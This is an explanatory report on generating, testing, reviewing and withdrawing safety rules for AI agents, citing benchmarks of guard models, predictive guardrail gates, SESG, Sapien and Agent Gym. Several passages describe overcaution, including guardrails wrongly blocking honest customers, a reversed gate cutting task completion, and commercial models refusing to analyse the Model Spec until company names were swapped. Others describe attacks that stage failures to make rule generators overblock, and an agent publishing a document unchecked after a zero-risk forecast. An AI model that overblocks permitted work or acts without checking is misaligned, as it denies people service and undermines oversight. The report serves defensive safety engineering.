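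Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule at a time, which let them include three smaller guard models that cannot return a list. The scores below give partial credit by averaging over four levels of strictness. The loosest level allows about one missed rule and one false alarm in a typical case.

| Model | Whole policy | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 23.6 | 52.4 |
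| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 22.5 | 44.5 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | – | 27.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 6.5 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | – | 0.6 |

The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model more than doubled its score and nearly matched GPT-5.5. Most of its gain came on L1, where its score rose from 12.1 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on L1 but lost six on L0, which left its average almost unchanged.

The method has two drawbacks. A policy of 29 rules can need up to 29 separate judgments per conversation. The benchmark also gave the model the relevant context for each rule in advance, so the model did not have to find the exceptions. The shop would need its own record of which exceptions belong to which rule, and a generator that adds rules would have to keep that record up to date.

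### Testing a check in the running system

Replaying old traces shows which actions a rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. An agent blocked from issuing a second refund might ask a supervisor, give up, or find another way to pay the customer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured the effects of one kind of safety check. Before an agent acts, a second model predicts the consequences and whether they would break a safety rule. The researchers ran four agents under three conditions: no predictions, predictions that the agent could request but did not have to follow, and a gate that blocked risky actions and sent them back for revision. The tasks were digital office work and simulated household chores.

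The table compares results without predictions to results with the gate. Safe success means the agent finished a chore and passed the safety checks. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: safe success | Household: any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 | 96.2 → 92.6 |
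| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 | 98.7 → 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 | 97.5 → 94.0 |

The gate made all four agents safer in the office tasks, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely. With the gate, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text in the office tasks and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks. Optional predictions made two of the four agents slightly less safe in the office tasks. In one trace, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

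In another experiment, the researchers reversed the second model's predictions, so that the gate blocked what the model had predicted was safe and allowed what it had predicted was risky. Qwen's office safety score rose to 90.1, so the reversed gate would look better on safety alone. But Qwen's completion score fell to 13.7, and the agent probably caused less harm because it got so little done.

Accuracy can also be misleading. In a separate test on recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues found that predictors could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions were safe. In the example of a million requests, a rule that blocks nothing is more accurate (99.99%) than the rule that stops 90 attacks (99.5%).

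The study tested predictions, not generated rules, so its numbers don't apply to the shop, but its method does. The shop should run the agent with and without a new rule, on both attacks and ordinary requests, and compare safety, completed tasks and cost.

### Feeding the generator misleading failures

An attacker could also cause excessive blocking on purpose. A generator turns failures into rules, so someone who can stage failures has some influence over what the rules block. If a group of fraudsters made all their refund claims on gift orders, a generator that overgeneralizes might block refunds on every gift order, including those of honest customers.

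Network security researchers faced this problem two decades ago. They had built programs that compared malicious traffic with normal traffic and produced signatures, which are patterns of bytes for a filter to block. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a set of slides on a 2008 paper, traces such systems back to 2003 and says they were built because manual analysis was slow and error-prone, the same reason people now give for generating safety rules.

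*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate automatic signature generators into filtering out normal traffic and cutting off the network they were protecting. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack. *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, which they published a year later, argued that testing each signature on a collection of normal traffic before using it fails to prevent these attacks when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Their new attacks on two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google, depending on the site and the attack.

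A benign test built from past traffic could miss such a signature. That traffic contains nothing about a product that goes on sale next month and very little about pages that few people visit, so a rule that blocks either would pass the test.

Language models have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that use a safeguard's false positives to deny service to legitimate users. Yet recent generators of network rules tend to assume clean inputs. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) requires each rule to fire on the malware's traffic and not on benign traffic, but it assumes that rules are generated in a trusted environment and leaves adversaries who adapt to it for later work. The rules tested on 281 vulnerabilities likewise came from attack traffic that someone had already separated from normal traffic.

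The shop has three main defences, and none is enough alone:

- **Vet the inputs.** The generator should learn only from the shop's own tests and from incidents that a person has confirmed in the ledger. Fifty similar reports from linked accounts should count as one. This does most of the work, but an attacker who really steals money produces real incidents.
- **Test on benign cases.** The collection should be recent and include rare but important uses, such as refunds on gift orders. Basing the rule on the harm helps here too: whatever the fraudsters order or write, a limit on money paid without returned goods will not block gifts as such.
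- **Limit the rate.** The shop can cap how many new rules take effect in a day and how many requests a new rule may block before someone looks at it. A cap of 0.1% on the service with a million requests would stop a bad rule after 1,000 blocks. It should alert a person, though, and not switch the rule off automatically, or an attacker could disable a good rule by sending enough attacks to reach the cap.

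Tests of resistance to manipulation also need to measure refusals of harmless requests. Choi and colleagues report that planting false notes in Membrane's memory changed the success rate of attacks by less than one percentage point. But an allergy attack would increase refusals of harmless requests while leaving that rate unchanged or even lowering it.

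## How people review, approve and withdraw generated rules

The shop now has a draft rule, results on cases the rule's author never saw, and a count of the legitimate refunds it would delay. Someone still has to decide whether to use the rule, which involves five decisions.

| Decision | At the shop | What testing can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a failure? | Does the shop object to paying $500 in three parts? | The trace and the ledger show what the agent paid |
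| What should have happened? | Should the agent refuse, ask a supervisor, or wait for the goods? | Very little, because a test needs this answer before it can score anything |
| Does the wording say so? | Does "refund" include store credit? | People and models can apply the rule to the same cases and compare their verdicts |
| Is the cost acceptable? | How many honest customers may the rule delay? | The number of customers delayed and the money saved |
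| When should it start? | Today, after a trial, or after the holiday rush? | Whether the rule works in the shop's software |

Whether a rule is worth the inconvenience it causes is the decision most easily mistaken for a technical one. Suppose a rule would prevent $600 of wrongful refunds in a typical month but make 40 honest customers wait a day for a supervisor. The shop would save $15 for each honest customer it delays. Testing can provide the $600 and the 40, but it can't determine whether saving $15 justifies making a good customer wait a day. The head of customer service should probably decide that, not the engineer who ran the tests.

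### Where people step in

Existing systems differ in which decisions they leave to people. In SESG, which Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guardrail, people mainly decide whether a failure is real. SESG retrains a small classifier on new examples instead of writing rules, so people have no new text to approve.

Sangfor's security team learns of some threats from customers, internal tests and published research. SESG also searches live traffic for conversations that differ in meaning from everything in the training data. It groups the most unusual ones and sends the team any group of at least 30. The team decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. Once someone confirms a threat, the software writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and scores the result. People take over if it fails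 twice.

Between April and June 2026, 15 threats required an update. SESG dealt with 14, and the security team took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues put the human work at about two hours per threat, against 40 to 90 hours for the old process. This comparison overstates the time SESG saves, because the two hours are staff time, while in the paper's timing chart the 40 to 90 hours are the time from start to finish. SESG takes 16 to 24 hours from start to finish, still much less than the old process.

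SESG clears a new version for release if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. Whoever chose those thresholds decided in advance how much error to accept. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a classifier that catches every attack could wrongly block 10% of the harmless requests and still score 95. The released versions wrongly blocked only 1.5% and 1.7% on the two threats for which the paper reports this rate. The five-point limit applies only to the drop from one version to the next, so small losses could add up over many rounds.

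Ming and colleagues say that people act at only two points, confirming threats and taking over failures. They also mention a "release review", but don't explain who carries it out or what it covers. They keep the confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison. Confirmation helps against staged failures, but a person who confirms a real attack has not checked the 4,000 examples the software then writes.

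In *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), people review the wording of the generated rules. The system starts from an application's design documents and code instead of failed tests. A language model extracts statements about what the application may receive and produce, a second model checks them, and the software turns them into instructions for a small model that acts as the guardrail. Security engineers can approve the draft, edit it, or reject it and have the system generate a new one from corrected documents. For both internal applications in the paper, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, the engineers asked for changes and deployed the draft after minimal edits.

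*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco revises its constitutions, documents that each define one category of harm, such as harassment, so that models can label conversations consistently. A person starts each revision by naming the problem, and might write that a conversation "should not be flagged, it is professional criticism". A model then revises the relevant passage and checks it against the rest of the document and the constitutions for other categories. The person accepts the change, rejects it or gives new directions.

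Models from several companies then label real conversations using the new text. Where they disagree, software traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts an edit for a person to review. After each accepted edit, the models label the same conversations again to check that the edit solved the problem and caused no new ones. On conversations not used in the revisions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 per 1,000 when they had only a paragraph-long definition. With the full constitution, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for three of the stronger models. As with the OpenAI models that all refused to write the vaccine essay, agreement doesn't show that the definition is right, so a person still has to rule on each edit.

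The arrangement closest to the shop's needs comes from Google Cloud. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for correcting an agent that processes invoices. An expert looks at a case and explains the mistake in plain language, and a model proposes a rule. Before the expert sees the rule, ordinary code checks whether it has the right format, whether it applies to the case, and which other cases in a sample it would affect. If it affects cases it shouldn't, the model narrows it, up to three times. If the problem remains, the expert sees the rule with a warning. No rule takes effect without explicit approval, and the paper suggests a second approver, such as a senior manager, for some settings. It includes a working example but no measurements of how well the arrangement performs.

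Commercial tools can require less review. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* documentation describes how its product for testing AI applications generates guardrail policies from successful attacks. Users can test the policies and then save them, so a person accepts the first set. The documentation mentions no separate approver, and no approval step when a user later regenerates the policies to include new failures. Regeneration replaces the automated policies and keeps those that people added by hand. A user can delete a bad automated policy, but it may come back when someone regenerates the set.

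### Releasing rules without approval

Some researchers think people don't need to check generated policies at all. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, the model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes down which sequences of actions the agent may take. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy might require the agent to look up the invoices first, and then allow one payment to Acme for an amount on one of those invoices.

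To test these policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on the short tasks in AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks in the largest test, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 32%. The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than it did without a policy. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that current models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

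Xiao and colleagues say that people must validate and correct the incident rules that GPT-5 wrote for AIR. Some were impossible to carry out, such as one that required the agent to restore a file it had permanently deleted. Yet AIR's guardrail rules take effect without an approval step, which the paper presents as an advantage. CAITLYN also releases any rule that passes its automatic checks.

Much of the disagreement comes from how long a rule lasts. A Sapien policy lasts for one task. If it is too strict, that task fails, and the user is there to notice. A rule written after a failed test applies to everyone until somebody removes it. In the earlier example, one such rule wrongly blocked about 5,000 of a service's million daily requests. The number of rules to review also differs. Nobody could read a new policy for each of a million requests, but a company that adds a few rules a month,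 as Sangfor did with its updates, can read every one.

The input a rule is generated from also matters. Sapien's generator receives only a trusted user's request, so text planted in an email or web page normally can't influence the policy unless the request tells the agent to follow instructions from such a source, such as a to-do list on a website. A generator that learns from failures is given material that an attacker may have written or staged.

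The shop could not copy Sapien's approach directly, because the request comes from the customer. A policy that faithfully reflected "Give me $500 back" would allow the refund. Someone at the shop has to set the refund limit.

Tiffany and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their position. Their generator sometimes wrote a looser policy than the task needed, such as one that named the folder where the agent could write but not the file. It also blocked legitimate work by guessing wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the place as "London Luxury". They add that large transfers or deletions may still need a person's confirmation, because the request alone doesn't show how much risk the user will tolerate. Their results make a reasonable case for skipping review of short-lived policies based on trusted requests, but a much weaker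 one for skipping review of permanent rules based on attacks.

### Whether reviewers notice bad rules

An approval step protects the shop only if the reviewer would notice a bad rule. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, can lead a person to accept wrong advice or miss a problem the computer didn't point out. Research on it comes largely from fields such as aviation and medicine, where the computer raises an alarm or suggests a diagnosis. None of the papers on these rule-writing systems measures how often reviewers approve a bad rule, but some of their results suggest where review is likely to fail.

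Reviewers can easily miss rules that a generated draft leaves out, because they see only the rules it contains. When Kholkar and Ahuja compared generated policies with ones that security engineers had written themselves, the best model had found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the human resources application and 19.4% for the security centre. These percentages fit 21 missing rules out of 45 and 29 out of 36. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the drafts that the engineers approved after minimal edits, so it is unclear whether they overlooked this many. Reviewers can guard against such omissions by writing a short list of what the policy should cover before they open the draft.

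Long rules are hard for people to apply as written. Berlin and Swanda had annotators label 392 conversations from HarmBench using the full constitutions, one of which is over 300 lines long. Three leading models labelled the same conversations using the same documents. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 lacked a unanimous verdict on whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
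|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is only about two conversations, but for non-violent crime it is large. Berlin and Swanda read the 91 cases, across the categories, in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed. Some annotators had put a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, without checking whether it also met the definition they had been given. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the document's test for harassment.

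The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers had revised the constitutions until models agreed and had not done the same with people. It still suggests that someone who approves a long rule may be approving what they remember of it. The shop's reviewer should apply the draft to a few cases before seeing the software's verdicts.

Too many drafts can also wear reviewers down. In VeriSpec's search of the Model Spec, requiring evidence for each conflict cut the number of reports from 221 to 13. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each report would need about 37 hours for the longer list and a little over two for the shorter one. Xie and colleagues had two people judge each report separately before comparing verdicts, which is sensible because the second reader can't defer to the first.

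High marks for trust, like those that practitioners gave AutoSpec's explanations, are a poor substitute for such checks.

### What the reviewer should see

A good review file puts everything the reviewer needs in one place. The shop's might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the file | Refund rule |
|---|---|
| Failure | The trace of $200, $200 and $100 on one order, and the name of the person who confirmed in the ledger that no supervisor had approved it |
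| Old text | "Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval." |
| New text | "Refunds on one order, in any form and over any period, need a supervisor's approval once they total more than $200. Payments returned by the bank and refunds for goods the warehouse has received do not count." |
| Held-out results | Stops 11 of 12 independent cases from families the author never saw, and misses a discount on the next order. The author compared six drafts. |
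| Legitimate cases blocked | Holds 44 of last month's 3,000 refunds, of which staff judged 40 to be honest. Ten of these appear in full. |
| Other rules affected | Can delay the full refund promised for faulty goods if the customer hasn't sent them back |
| Dates and owner | Two-week trial from 1 March, review on 1 September, head of customer service responsible |

The individual cases matter more than the totals. A reviewer who sees only "40 of 3,000" may dismiss it as harmless, not knowing that one of the 40 had received a broken cot. The file should also show the old and new text side by side, because a model asked to add one exception may make other changes without flagging them. Berlin and Swanda's system presents each edit this way, together with the disagreement that prompted it. Agent Gym saves the approver's name, the date and the cases for which the expert wanted the rule, so anyone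 who later considers removing the rule can find out why it exists.

The shop can measure how well its reviewers catch bad rules by planting some among the real drafts. Airports test their screeners similarly by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A planted draft might count refunds per conversation when the limit is per order, copy a detail from the failed test, or drop the exception for returned goods. The software has to keep these drafts from going live even if a reviewer approves them.

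Reviewers who catch 14 of 20 planted rules have a success rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. The shop also has to count how many good drafts they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20. Knowing which kinds of mistake reviewers miss is probably more useful than knowing the rate. For example, if nobody notices a change from "order" to "conversation", the file could highlight every change in what a limit applies to.

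### Trial runs, expiry and withdrawal

Before enforcing a rule, the shop can run it in a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Promptfoo's guardrails, for example, can return "log" or "warn" as well as "block", and the application determines what happens in each case. If last month is typical, the refund rule would hold about 20 refunds in a two-week trial, few enough for someone to read them all, but only one or two in a single day. A two-week trial in March would still show little about how well the rule works on gift returns in January.

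The rule doesn't block anything during the trial, which may be acceptable when the shop is losing $600 a month, but not when its agent is giving out customers' addresses. For a serious danger, the shop can enforce a temporary rule at once and review it the next day. Like a replay of old traces, a trial doesn't show how anyone would react to a block. To find out, the shop might next enforce the rule on a tenth of its orders and compare the results with the rest.

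Temporary rules should expire automatically, because people tend to forget them once the emergency is over. For permanent rules, an expiry date should prompt a review instead. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose flagging rules that have matched no case for some time, though they haven't yet built this feature. A rule that never fires may be obsolete, or it may cover a rare but serious danger, and reviewers can't tell which from the count alone. They also suggest that when a rule fires constantly, developers should fix the agent itself and then retire the rule. A safety rule is worth keeping even after the fix, because a later update to the agent could bring the old behaviour back.

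Withdrawing a rule can be hard because rules depend on one another. Agent Gym lets people switch off a single rule without deleting it, and backs up the whole set before every change. The shop's new rule replaces its old limit on refunds, so switching off only the new rule leaves the agent with no limit. Restoring the complete earlier policy from the backup avoids this, but also undoes every other change made since. Either way, the shop should rerun its tests, as it does after any amendment.

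SESG can also go back to an earlier version of its classifier. It trains each version from the same starting model rather than from the previous version, so a bad round doesn't affect the next one, provided that Sangfor also removes the bad examples from the training data. Similarly, if the shop withdraws a rule but leaves the original failure in the rule generator's input, the generator may propose the same rule again. The shop should record why it withdrew the rule and give that record to the generator and the next reviewer.

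Restoring the old policy doesn't help customers the bad rule has already turned away. If the shop logs which policy version it used for each request, it can find those customers and pay them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their documents

OpenAI keeps a public changelog for the Model Spec. Anthropic sought comments on its January 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to its announcement.

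The two companies disclose much less about the role of failed tests. Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution links its passages to the failures that may have prompted them, so readers can't tell whether a sentence came from an adversarial test, a complaint, a legal requirement or a change of mind. OpenAI does publish test prompts for the Model Spec. Xie and colleagues noticed that these are grouped by short codes that also appear in the document, which suggests that each code marks the principle a prompt is meant to test. They found 279 codes and added 126 for principles that had none. If the codes work this way, nearly a third of the principles may have no published test of their own.

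Publishing a specification lets outsiders look for faults in it. When Xie and colleagues examined OpenAI's Model Spec, commercial models often refused to analyse it in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones. The researchers sent five conflicts to OpenAI but don't report any change to the text as a result.
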